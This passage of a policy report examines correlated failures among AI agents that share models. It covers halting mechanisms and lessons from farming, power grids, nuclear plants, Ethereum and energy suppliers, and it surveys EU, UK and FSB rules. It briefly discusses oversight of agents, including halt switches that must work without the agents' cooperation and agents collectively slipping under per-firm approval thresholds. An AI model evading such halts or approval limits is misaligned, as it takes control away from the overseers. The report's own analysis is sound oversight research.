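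AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because agents running on the same model might all estimate the same chance of a halt and sell together, whereas human investors will disagree. Keeping the threshold secret would make a halt harder to anticipate, though agents could learn roughly where the threshold is from past halts. A measure that slows trading without stopping it, such as the participation limit in Kohli's simulation, gives agents less reason to rush.

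In her speech, Breeden also asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" in case faulty AI models cause a market meltdown. These would limit or stop trading across the whole market. She raised this as a question for research, not a plan. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of AI agents lead to herding.

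Existing circuit breakers stop everyone from trading when prices fall far enough, whatever the cause. A halt triggered by a faulty model could start before prices had moved much, but only if someone could detect the fault. If it stopped only the affected agents, people could keep buying, but exchanges would first need to know which orders came from which model.

### Designing a halt for agents

Most groups of agents have no share index to watch, so the operator has to choose what to measure. Tomašev and colleagues suggest the rate of transactions between agents, whether one group is using a large share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. These measures could reveal agents passing a message round in a loop or rushing for the same trucks, but not five importers booking containers into a closed terminal at their usual rate. To catch that, the operator would need to measure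 results, such as the share of bookings that the port rejects.

The threshold also has to allow for ordinary busy periods. Suppose a port slows all agents when bookings in one minute exceed a level that normal traffic exceeds once in 10,000 minutes. Normal traffic would then trigger a false alarm about once a week. If the rule required two such minutes in a row, false alarms would come about once in 190 years if busy minutes were independent, but one late ship can cause a whole hour of rebooking, so they would be far more frequent.

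Someone must also have the right to trigger the halt. After a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that effective human oversight requires the person responsible to have the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A marketplace operator might be able to disconnect an agent but not see the logs that explain its behaviour, while the provider might have the logs but no authority over the marketplace. Jenkins and colleagues leave open who should be able to suspend an agent's approval.

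People may also be too slow to respond. If the number of affected agents doubles every minute, one becomes 32 after five minutes and more than 1,000 after ten. It therefore makes sense to let software impose a brief, local slowdown on its own, but to require a person's approval for a long or general halt. The halt switch needs protection from attackers, who could otherwise stop every agent with a false alarm. It also has to work even if the agents it controls don't cooperate.

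Slowing the agents may be enough. In the earlier formula, k is the number of meetings an affected agent has before somebody deals with it, so it equals meetings per hour multiplied by the hours until then. Suppose an agent has 12 meetings an hour, passes a fault on in a tenth of them, and stays undetected for two hours. It will affect 2.4 others. With four meetings an hour, it will affect 0.8, and the fault will die out. But if nobody is looking for affected agents, slowing them only postpones the spread. Halting the agents completely is safer when one more action could do serious harm.

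Tomašev and colleagues propose several levels of response, from higher transaction costs or message limits for part of a market to a pause on all non-essential activity. They add that a halt must reach tasks an agent has delegated to others. If an importer stops its booking agent but not the second agent that the booking agent hired to find trucks, the trucks will still arrive.

Under their proposal, activity resumes fully once overseers have identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The operator should also clean the agents' saved notes, or the fault may start again. A halt also creates a backlog. If agents normally make 100 bookings a minute, a 15-minute halt leaves 1,500 waiting. A system that can handle 120 a minute can clear only 20 of these each minute while new bookings arrive, so it needs another 75 minutes to catch up. Releasing all 1,500 at once could trigger the breaker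 again, so the operator should restart agents in small groups.

A halt can do serious harm. Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell shares, but an agent that controls a cold store or orders blood for a hospital may be unable to stop safely without a fallback. Suppose a halt would spoil food worth $1 million but prevent all the losses from a cascade that would cost $10 million. The halt is worthwhile only when the chance of a real cascade is above 10 per cent. The firms that lose the food may not be the ones the halt protects, which makes the decision harder to accept.

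Exempting essential services avoids some of this harm, but someone has to decide which services qualify before an emergency, and every firm has a reason to call its own agents essential. Exempt agents can also keep spreading the fault. A hospital's ordering agent could keep working under tighter limits, accepting instructions only from hospital staff and ordering only from its usual suppliers until the halt ends.

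## What happened when other fields required diversity or backup?

No one yet has results from a rule that requires AI agents to differ. Farmers, electricity companies, nuclear plants and the operators of the Ethereum network have worked under comparable rules, some of them for decades. Their experience shows how people respond when a rule requires them to diversify or keep a backup, though it cannot settle what would work for AI.

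### Fields that farmers must leave unprotected

Many American farmers grow maize and cotton that carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The gene makes the plants produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars or beetles. If nearly every plant contains the protein, most of the insects that survive to breed will be resistant to it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves the seed, therefore requires refuges, where insects without resistance can live on plants that lack the protein.

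If one insect in a million is resistant, then of a million that hatch on Bt maize, one survives. If a fifth of the maize is refuge, another 250,000 insects grow up there, almost all of them susceptible, so the survivor will almost certainly mate with one of them. If an insect needs a copy of the resistance gene from each parent to be resistant, the offspring will die on Bt plants. But if the plants contain too little of the Bt protein, offspring with a single copy may survive, and resistance will spread faster. Scientific advisers to the EPA therefore recommended in 1998 that a high dose be combined with a refuge.

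The size of the refuge depends on the pest, the region and the number of proteins that act against the same pest. EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* gives these minimum sizes for a separate refuge:

| Type of maize | Corn Belt | Cotton-growing regions |
|---|---|---|
| One protein against caterpillars | 20% | 50% |
| Two or more proteins against caterpillars | 5% | 20% |
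| One protein against rootworm, a beetle | 20% | 20% |
| Two or more proteins against rootworm | 5% | 5% |

Refuges are larger in cotton regions because one caterpillar species feeds on both crops, so successive generations can be exposed to the proteins twice in a season. Crops that make two proteins can have a smaller refuge because an insect has to resist both to survive. If one insect in a million resists each protein and the two kinds of resistance are unrelated, one in a trillion resists both. The EPA also considers whether resistance to one protein brings resistance to the other, because both could then fail together.

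Seed companies enforce the refuge requirement on their own customers. The EPA's terms for one company, Syngenta, required farmers to sign binding contracts to plant the refuge. Companies run anonymous surveys and visit farms. A farmer who breaks the rule gets a warning, and one who breaks it two years in a row can lose access to the company's Bt seed. In 2011 the companies handed the visits to an independent third party, which concentrated on high-risk areas and on farmers who had bought too little refuge seed, according to Farm Progress (2011).

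Many farmers still did not comply. Industry surveys found that 11 to 46 per cent of maize growers failed to plant their required separate refuges between 2011 and 2016, as DTN Progressive Farmer's *How to Save Bt* (2020) reports. A farmer who plants a refuge gives up some protection and has a second kind of seed to manage, while much of the benefit goes to neighbours. For some products, the companies solved this by mixing the two kinds of seed in one bag, so that anyone who plants the bag plants a refuge. In cotton regions, however, growers who use the mixture against caterpillars must still plant a separate refuge.

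The EPA says refuges have largely succeeded in delaying resistance, though it is judging its own rule. Corn rootworm is a partial exception. AgWeb's *Refuge on the Rise* reports that the EPA drew a "red zone" of resistance risk across parts of seven states, from eastern South Dakota to western Indiana, and said that 70 per cent of maize acres there should use crop rotation, several proteins or similar measures. The EPA's warning signs include growing maize after maize, planting the same Bt trait every year and patchy compliance with the refuge rule. These habits often occur together, so the zone does not show how much resistance came from missing refuges.

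An attacker looking for a message that fools the most popular AI model is like the insect in one respect: the reward grows with the number of identical targets. But refuges work through mating, which dilutes resistance in the next generation, whereas a successful attack can be copied without weakening it. We therefore can't use the refuge percentages to decide how many agents should run on a different model. The compliance record is more relevant, because firms choosing models face a similar conflict between their own costs and other people's benefit.

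### Solar panels that would all switch off at once

European power grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Germany's technical rules once made small solar installations disconnect at 50.2 Hz. When there were few panels, this was harmless and slightly reduced the surplus. As panels multiplied, the rule became dangerous, because a modest surplus on a sunny day could switch them all off and cause a severe shortage.

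FNN, a German body that writes technical rules for power networks, reported in its *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) that about 315,000 installations needed a refit. Their combined capacity was about 9 gigawatts (GW), while continental Europe sizes its fastest reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW. Each inverter, the device that connects a solar panel to the grid, would have been working as designed, so testing them one by one would not have found a fault. This is a clear case of synchronised action created by a safety rule.

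FNN considered two main remedies. Different types of inverter could switch off at different frequencies, or inverters could reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. If 9 GW switched off in ten equal steps, for example, each step would remove 0.9 GW, well within the reserves. The early steps might also stop the frequency from rising, so that the later ones would not happen.

An ordinance that took effect on 26 July 2012 required network operators to refit the installations so that they would disconnect in stages, according to *Systemstabilitätsverordnung in Kraft getreten* (2012), a bulletin from the German energy industry association BDEW. The ordinance exempted installations of 10 kilowatts or less, which included those on most family homes. Operators had three years to do the work and had to send qualified technicians, according to *technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung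 (SysStabV)* (2012), by the network operator Stadtwerke Flensburg. All electricity customers paid for the work through network charges and the surcharge that then supported renewable energy.

pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that technicians had refitted 200,000 installations, about 63 per cent of FNN's count, by August 2014. One group of about 90,000 missed its May deadline because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Gradual reduction has been compulsory for new inverters across Europe since 2018. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that it has helped steady the frequency in real disturbances.

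Of the six cases, this one most resembles the dispersed risk settings in Kohli's simulated market, because the fix changed only the point at which each inverter acted and nobody had to buy a different brand. The comparison works well for agents with explicit limits, such as a rule to sell when volatility passes 12 per cent. It works less well for an agent that decides by reading the news, because its behaviour may not depend on a single adjustable number. Inverters also don't respond to one another strategically, whereas a trading agent might sell early if it knew that others had lower thresholds.

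How the problem arose may matter as much to AI as how it was solved. A regulator that tried to make each agent safer by telling them all to stop at the same level of risk could give them a new reason to stop at the same time.

### A second way to shut down a reactor

A nuclear reactor's protection system usually has several identical channels, so that one broken channel cannot prevent a shutdown. If all the channels run the same software, a single error can disable them all at once. *BTP 7-19* (2015), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), warns that such errors could defeat the redundancy in the hardware. The NRC traces its approach to a 1979 assessment of an early computer-based protection system, seven years before Knight and Leveson published their experiment.

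The clearest example of the danger is a hardware failure at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. On 25 February 1983, the plant's protection system ordered a shutdown, but two redundant circuit breakers both failed to open because the same type of part had stuck in each. About 30 seconds later, an operator shut the reactor down by hand, using a command that also worked a second, different mechanism in the breakers. The following year, the NRC adopted a rule requiring pressurised-water reactors, the most common American type, to have separate equipment that starts the emergency feedwater and stops the turbine. This equipment must differ from the normal shutdown system from the sensor's output to the final device. Some designs must also have a second system for inserting the control rods.

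For digital systems, the NRC in 1993 asked each applicant to assume that shared software had failed and work out what would happen in each type of accident, rather than telling plants to buy a second brand of software. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different way to perform that function, or a different function that would adequately protect the public. The applicant had to explain why the same fault was unlikely to affect both the original and the backup. Operators also needed displays and manual controls that did not depend on the computers running the shared software.

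The NRC has since made the requirement more flexible. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), Dorman, the agency's senior manager, asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to justify their designs, including designs with no diverse automatic backup. The resulting policy, set out in *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, still requires applicants to analyse each assumed failure, but the depth of the analysis can now match the risk. NRC staff review the analysis before they approve a system, under guidance last revised in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024).

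The plant must buy, test and maintain a second system, which can also shut down the reactor when nothing is wrong. It is hard to say whether the software rule has prevented accidents, because entire protection systems fail so rarely that there is little data. The Salem case supports having a different kind of backup, but the backup there was a person, and one event cannot show how often it would work.

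A company that deploys AI agents could usefully start the same way, by assuming that its model fails everywhere at once, without first estimating how likely that is. It could then show which tasks would stop safely, which would continue another way, and which would do harm. Regulators can ask for this analysis of a nuclear plant because one company runs the plant, one agency licenses it, and its safety functions are few and well defined. A population of agents with many owners has no single applicant to carry out the analysis.

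### Ethereum's fines for failing together

Ethereum is a public network for recording payments and other transactions. Its operators run "validators", each traditionally backed by a deposit of 32 ETH, the network's currency. Validators vote on which transactions are valid. Operators can choose among several programs, called clients, that separate teams have written to the same specification. The network treats a record as final once validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it.

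Under these voting rules, if a client run by more than a third of validators stops working, the rest cannot finalise anything. If a client run by more than two-thirds has a bug that accepts an invalid transaction, the network can finalise a false record. *Client diversity*, a page on Ethereum's website, therefore recommends that every client ideally stay below 33 per cent, but nobody enforces this limit.

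The network relies on penalties instead. Validators that cast contradictory votes lose part of their deposit, which is called slashing. Besides a smaller fixed penalty, each pays an amount that grows with the share of all deposits slashed in the surrounding weeks:

correlation penalty = deposit × the smaller of 1 and (3 × share of deposits slashed)

If validators with 1 per cent of deposits are at fault, each loses about 1 ETH of its 32. At 10 per cent, each loses 9.6 ETH, and at one-third each loses everything. Obol Labs, which sells software for running validators, also puts the point of total loss at about a third in *Ethereum's Correlation Risks*, whereas *Client diversity* puts it at two-thirds. The multiplier of three matches Obol's figure.

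A second penalty, the inactivity leak, applies when the network cannot finalise its record. It reduces the deposits of absent validators until those still voting hold two-thirds of what remains. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, describes both penalties as intended to encourage diversity, because an operator on a little-used client is unlikely to fail at the same time as many others. Enforcement needs no inspectors, because the votes are public and the network's software deducts the money.

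The penalties did not prevent concentration. In January 2024, a bug in the Nethermind client took validators offline for four hours. An estimated 84 per cent of validators used a rival client, Geth, at around that time, according to Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*. The other clients together had only about 16 per cent, so Nethermind's failure could not stop the network, but a similar failure in Geth would have. Within a week, 6 per cent of node operators had switched clients. A small failure in a competing client seems to have prompted switching that the threat of losing an entire deposit had not, although one week's figure does not show whether the change lasted.

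The threat was weak, probably because the expected loss was small. An operator who puts the chance of a disastrous Geth bug at one in 10,000 a year expects to lose 0.0032 ETH a year on a 32 ETH deposit. Switching to a less familiar program could easily cost more than that in staff time. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, questions whether penalties are enough if they apply only in exceptional attacks that may never happen. Penalizing small failures that coincide would give operators a more regular reason to use different programs, but it would also penalize some operators whose failures coincided by chance.

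Even counting clients is difficult. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) explains that after the tool blockprint ended that year, the most reliable source of data on one type of client was relays, services that pass blocks of transactions to validators. Each relay has data only on the validators that use it. If it is hard to measure which programs the members of a public network run, private firms' use of AI models will be at least as hard to measure.

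A correlation charge on AI agents, like the tax that Meng and Chen proposed, would also lack Ethereum's deposits, voting records and proof of fault. Ethereum validators pay their deposits in advance, so the network can always collect. Their votes are on record, and a contradictory pair of votes proves fault, whereas simultaneous sales by two trading agents do not.

### Enough reserve to lose the largest power station

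Power grids must survive the sudden loss of any single large element, such as a power station or a transmission line. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, because a system of N elements has to work with N − 1. SONI's *Operating Security Standards* (2026), which governs Northern Ireland's grid, applies the rule under "prevailing system conditions". The operator therefore has to reassess the system as the weather, demand and the set of running power stations change. For generation, the rule comes down to:

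fast reserve ≥ the largest loss that one fault can cause

If a grid must keep enough fast reserve to cover the loss of its largest station, a grid supplied by ten stations of 100 megawatts (MW) needs 100 MW of reserve. If one 500 MW station replaces five of them, the grid needs 500 MW of reserve, even though total output has not changed. The rule makes it more expensive to rely on one large source, but it doesn't specify who makes the equipment or how many companies there should be.

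Operators arrange the reserves in layers. ENTSO-E (2012), the association of European grid operators, says the first layer must be large enough to contain a "reference incident", the largest sudden loss the grid plans for. According to Pasquadibisceglie's *System Operation Guideline*, the first layer starts automatically within seconds, the second within minutes, and a manually controlled third within 15 minutes. Slower reserves then replace those already in use, so that the grid is ready for another loss.

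Compliance with grid reserve rules is continuous and easy to express in numbers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid enters an official "alert state" if its reserve capacity is down by more than 20 per cent for over 30 minutes and the operator cannot replace it. Companies must pass technical tests before selling reserves, and operators must reassess them at least every five years. Grid users pay for the reserves through their bills.

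On 9 August 2019, Great Britain's grid lost more generation than the rule assumed. After lightning struck a transmission line, the Hornsea offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas power station lost output almost simultaneously. Many small generators also disconnected because their protective settings reacted to the same disturbance. The losses reached 1,878 MW, but the operator held only about 1,000 MW of fast reserve, to cover the largest single loss. The grid's frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic switches cut off about 1.1 million customers, or roughly 5 per cent of demand, to protect the rest of the grid. Network companies restored their power within about 45 minutes.

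The railways took much longer to recover. Dozens of trains of two closely related models had shut down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz, and some could not restart until a technician arrived. Planning under the N-1 rule had excluded several large losses at once as too unlikely, but a shared cause made them happen together. The preset disconnection of customers then limited the blackout and kept it from becoming national.

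An N-1 rule for AI would require the other providers to have enough spare capacity to replace the largest. In the earlier example of three providers, the other two had to take on 67 per cent more work. For consumer chatbots, where one provider had 80.5 per cent of usage, the others would have to keep more than four times their usual load in reserve. That would be extremely expensive, though less so if the market became less concentrated.

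The analogy with electricity reserves fails in two respects. A kilowatt-hour is the same whichever station generates it, but an agent moved to another model may interpret its instructions differently. Spare capacity also helps only when a provider stops, so it won't correct the errors of a widely used model that keeps running but misreads every port notice.

### Taking over a failed supplier's customers

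British households buy gas and electricity from retail suppliers, which pay others to produce and deliver it. When a supplier goes bankrupt, the regulator, Ofgem, can appoint another as "supplier of last resort" to take over its customers. Standard condition 8 of each supplier's licence obliges it to accept such an appointment (Ofgem, 2020). Condition 9 lets the new supplier claim certain costs with Ofgem's consent (Ofgem, 2022).

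Before 2021, Britain's system for dealing with failed energy suppliers had handled occasional failures at little cost. Wholesale gas prices then rose nearly sixfold between February and December 2021, and by May 2022, 29 suppliers with about four million customers had failed. *The energy supplier market* (2022), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, traces what happened.

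Ofgem moved 2.4 million customers of 28 failed suppliers to ten others, three of which took about three-quarters of the customers. Nearly all customers kept their supply throughout. Fewer than 100 households with prepayment meters reported being cut off during the transfer, in some cases because the new supplier could not contact the failed firm's metering company or had not received details of urgent problems.

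The handover of records went less smoothly than the supply of energy. Customers waited for credit balances because failed suppliers or their administrators were slow to pass on data. Some people in debt lost their repayment plans. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, estimated that the average customer paid £30 a month more until the end of their original contract. An AI agent's customers could similarly lose their unfinished tasks.

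Ofgem estimated the total cost at £2.7 billion, or about £1,100 for each customer moved. Suppliers recovered most of it through charges on everyone's energy bills, about £94 per customer. Nearly three-quarters of the total arose because a government price cap stopped the new suppliers from charging their extra customers what the energy cost. Ofgem had not tested the cap in depth against a large price shock or considered how the cap would interact with the backup system.

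Bulb, a failed supplier with 1.6 million customers, was too large for the normal process because technical limits made it impossible to spread its customers over several suppliers. A court instead appointed administrators to keep the company running with public money. In November 2022, official forecasters put the gross cost to taxpayers at £6.5 billion, but the figure fell to £3.02 billion as wholesale prices dropped, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy*. Octopus Energy bought Bulb and repaid about £3 billion, and the BBC's *Octopus to repay £3bn to taxpayers for Bulb rescue* reported that the government stood to make a profit of £1.28 billion. This outcome was partly luck, because the government had chosen not to fix its energy prices in advance and taxpayers would have paid if prices had risen again.

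The failures also show that having many brands can give little protection. Britain had 70 household energy suppliers in mid-2018, up from 12 in 2010, but many of them had not bought enough energy in advance at fixed prices. The National Audit Office checked administrators' reports on 24 failed suppliers and found this problem mentioned for 17. The suppliers were separate companies with separate managers, but they reacted to the same price shock in the same way.

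The backup may even have encouraged suppliers to take risks. Ofgem had set low entry requirements for new suppliers because it thought that failure was normal in a competitive market and that customers would be safe. The watchdog concluded that shareholders effectively had nothing to lose by leaving the market. A risky supplier could make a profit if energy prices fell, while other suppliers' customers would pay for the rescue if prices rose.

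Ofgem has since placed more of the burden on suppliers before they fail. Its *Guidance* (2023) requires them to keep enough capital and to organise their operations so that a successor could take over efficiently. Ofgem (2025) includes a common minimum capital requirement and a procedure for protecting customers' credit balances.

A supplier of last resort for AI models would have a harder job. The British firms that failed were retailers, so the power stations and cables kept working. If an AI provider went bankrupt, its data centres might also survive, and an administrator could keep its models running while looking for a buyer, as happened with Bulb. But if a technical fault or a government order stopped the models, the new provider would have to supply different models that suited customers' work, as well as take over their accounts.

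### Settings, brands and bills

The six rules differ in what an inspector can measure, who pays and how anyone finds out whether the protection works.

| Rule | What an inspector can measure | Who pays | How the protection gets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize refuges | The size and position of the refuge | Mainly the farmer | Companies sample insects for resistance every year |
| German inverters | Each inverter's switch-off setting | All electricity customers | Real rises in frequency |
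| Nuclear protection | The equipment, but its independence is a matter of judgement | The plant's owner | Routine equipment tests, with analysis of software failures |
| Ethereum clients | Votes and deposits, but clients only indirectly | The operator who switches | Failures of minority clients |
| N-1 | Megawatts of reserve | All grid users | Tests of reserve suppliers and frequent real losses |
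| Supplier of last resort | Capital, records and plans for a handover | All energy customers | A few small failures before 2021 |

German network operators changed a setting in hundreds of thousands of devices without asking anyone to give up a preferred product. Ethereum's penalties left operators to choose their own brand of client, and 84 per cent chose the same one. The German refit was also compulsory and customers in general paid for it, whereas Ethereum operators could choose freely and bore their own switching costs. These differences make it hard to conclude from the two cases that rules should target settings rather than brands.

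The refuge rule partly separates these explanations. An inspector can measure a refuge as easily as a setting, yet compliance was poor when farmers bore the cost and seldom saw an inspector, so being easy to measure is not enough to get a rule followed. Compliance was best where someone else did the work, either technicians who visited the solar panels or seed companies that mixed the bags. An AI provider could do this work by varying its customers' default settings, but it has no obvious reason to do so unless it is paid or required to.

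Sharing costs can have opposite effects depending on when people pay. It removed an obstacle to completing the German refit before a blackout, but when energy suppliers failed, it protected households while weakening suppliers' incentive to avoid failure. If governments or industry funds ever pay for shared AI backups, they could limit the loss of incentive by charging each provider in advance according to the damage its failure would cause.

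Fields also differ in how well they have tested their backups. Power stations break down often, so grid operators regularly see how their reserves respond. Britain's energy regulator had dealt with only a few small failures, from which it could learn little about what would happen when one price shock hit everyone. Similarly, a company that rehearses switching to its backup model on its own learns little about what would happen if a large provider failed. Many companies would have to rehearse at the same time, and someone would need the authority to arrange it.

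## Who should oversee the population, and what do the rules require now?

No public body appears to have general authority over AI agents or the power to make their owners rehearse a mass switch together. The closest existing rules cover companies that sell high-risk AI systems, financial firms that rely on outside technology, and a short list of large technology suppliers.

### Backup as an option in the EU AI Act

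Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help run the electricity supply safely. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Companies may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so backup is optional. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

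Article 15 mentions other systems, so a company cannot ignore faults that come from another firm's agent, but it only has to make its own system resilient. If 20 vendors of hiring software each had a backup, and all the backups ran on the same model, every vendor might comply and one fault could still disable every backup. An agent that books freight is probably not high-risk, so Article 15 probably would not apply to it.

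### Exit plans and concentration in DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When a firm relies on a technology service for a critical or important function, it must have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. It must also identify alternatives, test the plan and review it periodically. DORA defines technology services broadly, so the definition probably covers access to a language model.

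Before signing such a contract, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier through other contracts. This tells the firm how concentrated its own suppliers are, but not how many other firms depend on the same ones. Suppose each of 100 banks buys one easily replaced service from the same model provider. No bank has a concentration problem of its own, but if the provider failed, all 100 would need a replacement at the same time.

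DORA deals with market-wide dependence on the same suppliers by letting EU supervisors designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They have designated 19 suppliers, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The first list, from November 2025, contains no company whose main business is developing AI models.

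The supervisors can inspect a designated supplier and make recommendations, but they cannot force it to follow them. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of the supplier's service. They need to use this power carefully, because an order to leave a large supplier would send all its customers to the remaining suppliers at once, just as an outage would.

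### Britain's critical suppliers

Britain's Treasury can designate suppliers as "critical third parties" if their failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. None of the nine designated suppliers is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

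Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to AI models through their clouds, but designating a cloud company does not necessarily bring those models under supervision, because oversight applies only to specific services on which the financial system depends.

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee the nine designated suppliers. They can collect information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for the suppliers. The suppliers must also follow six fundamental rules, similar to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

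In January 2026, after a cloud outage the previous October affected many financial firms, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the July designations but said specific AI firms might also need designating as finance came to use AI more.

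Some evidence supports starting with cloud companies. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships that firms reported, while the three largest model-access suppliers accounted for 54 per cent (Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026). But these are shares of relationships, so they don't show how much work would stop if a supplier failed.

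### No duty to use different models

None of these rules requires a firm or a market to use a variety of AI models, and no law elsewhere appears to do so. DORA comes closest because it requires a firm to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives such as using different suppliers, but the firm can still choose to stay with one. Even if it adds a second supplier, that supplier's model may make the same mistakes.

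Exit plans are more useful when a provider stops altogether, but only if they work. The British survey found that firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested exit plans. The survey's 196 respondents are not a representative sample of British financial firms, and firms that answer such surveys may be better prepared than those that don't.

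### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally but cannot make law. In June 2026 it published draft "sound practices" for firms that use AI, open for comment until 2 July. Under the draft, firms would limit what agents can do and require a person to approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. They could also adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees", as TechCentral (2026) reported.

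The FSB published its final version on 15 October. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that it contains 12 practices, four on governance across the company and eight on managing an AI system from selection to retirement. The practices include documenting where the firm uses AI, checking that its data are accurate and complete, and testing and monitoring each application. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the amount of human oversight should depend on how much harm an application could do, how autonomous and complex it is, and how well people can explain its workings.

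The main changes concerned agents. The FSB now says that higher-risk uses need more intensive human oversight, and that firms should define in advance when an agent should ask for approval. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB also replaced the phrase "synthetic employees" with a warning that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

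Comparing a population of agents to employees is also misleading. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm can run many agents from one specification, so one flaw appears in all of them at once. This would not happen with employees who think independently. Disciplining agents one at a time, as a personnel department might discipline employees, would miss the common cause.

The final practices are guidance and bind nobody unless a national regulator adopts them. They also address each institution separately. For example, if every bank required a person to approve any withdrawal above $10,000, a thousand agents at different banks could still each take $9,000 out of the same fund in a minute, withdrawing $9 million without triggering any approval.

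According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's financial stability committee warned in November 2026 that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even when each worked as intended. The committee thinks firms still make only limited use of agents in functions that matter to the whole financial system. In a survey, 22 per cent of the firms that answered in full had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The committee wants safeguards to grow with the authority firms give their agents.

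### Project Logos

Central banks are also building a way to study such agents. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes a simulated financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The BIS, which serves central banks, runs the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The researchers will compare language models with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. They want to learn how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

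BIS says the project's five aims include examining how agents amplify shocks during stress and testing interventions that might change their behaviour. It plans to produce a working simulation, a framework for experiments, observations about AI behaviour, and suggestions for further research. As of late November 2026, the project was still under way and had published no results.

The interventions could be the most useful part for an overseer. Kohli compared several remedies on agents that followed short sets of rules. Ross and colleagues used language models, but put only one model in each market. If Project Logos tested the same remedies in markets with one model and in markets with several, it could show whether Kohli's ranking holds for language models. Project Logos would still be a simulation, so central banks would have to check its agents against the behaviour of real ones.

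### What an overseer would have to do

An overseer's first task is to find out what the agents depend on. It also has to test how they behave together, direct them in an emergency and make sure backup is ready. DORA already requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and supervisors can combine these registers into a map of dependencies. An equivalent register for the food importers might list five different agent vendors. If the vendors also had to disclose their suppliers, the map might show that four of the agents ran on one model and that all five got port notices from one data company. In that case, replacing the model would still leave all five agents dependent on the data company.

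Incident reports show which agents actually failed together, which a map of possible joint failures cannot. Suppose 50 firms each have one serious agent failure a month, at unrelated times. Five failures in the same hour would then happen by chance only about once in 9,000 years. An overseer that received five such reports could be almost certain of a common cause, although each firm would see just one ordinary failure. For this to work, firms would have to report within hours and state which model and data sources the agent used.

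Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans to collect some of this information by extending its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Near-misses are especially useful because serious joint failures are rare. If five agents misread a notice and staff caught all five mistakes, the overseer would learn as much about the shared weakness as from a real shortage.

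Testing agents together requires competing companies to cooperate. In a 2025 essay, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents interact with those of other laboratories. It proposed neutral test environments, which the International Telecommunication Union, the network of national AI safety institutes or the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) could help coordinate.

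A joint stress test could give every agent in a copy of the market the same false notice and count how many acted on it. Testers could not try every mixture of models, because five models can make 26 groups of two or more and ten can make 1,013, even before varying how many agents run on each model. The overseer would need the dependency map to choose the mixtures that firms use.

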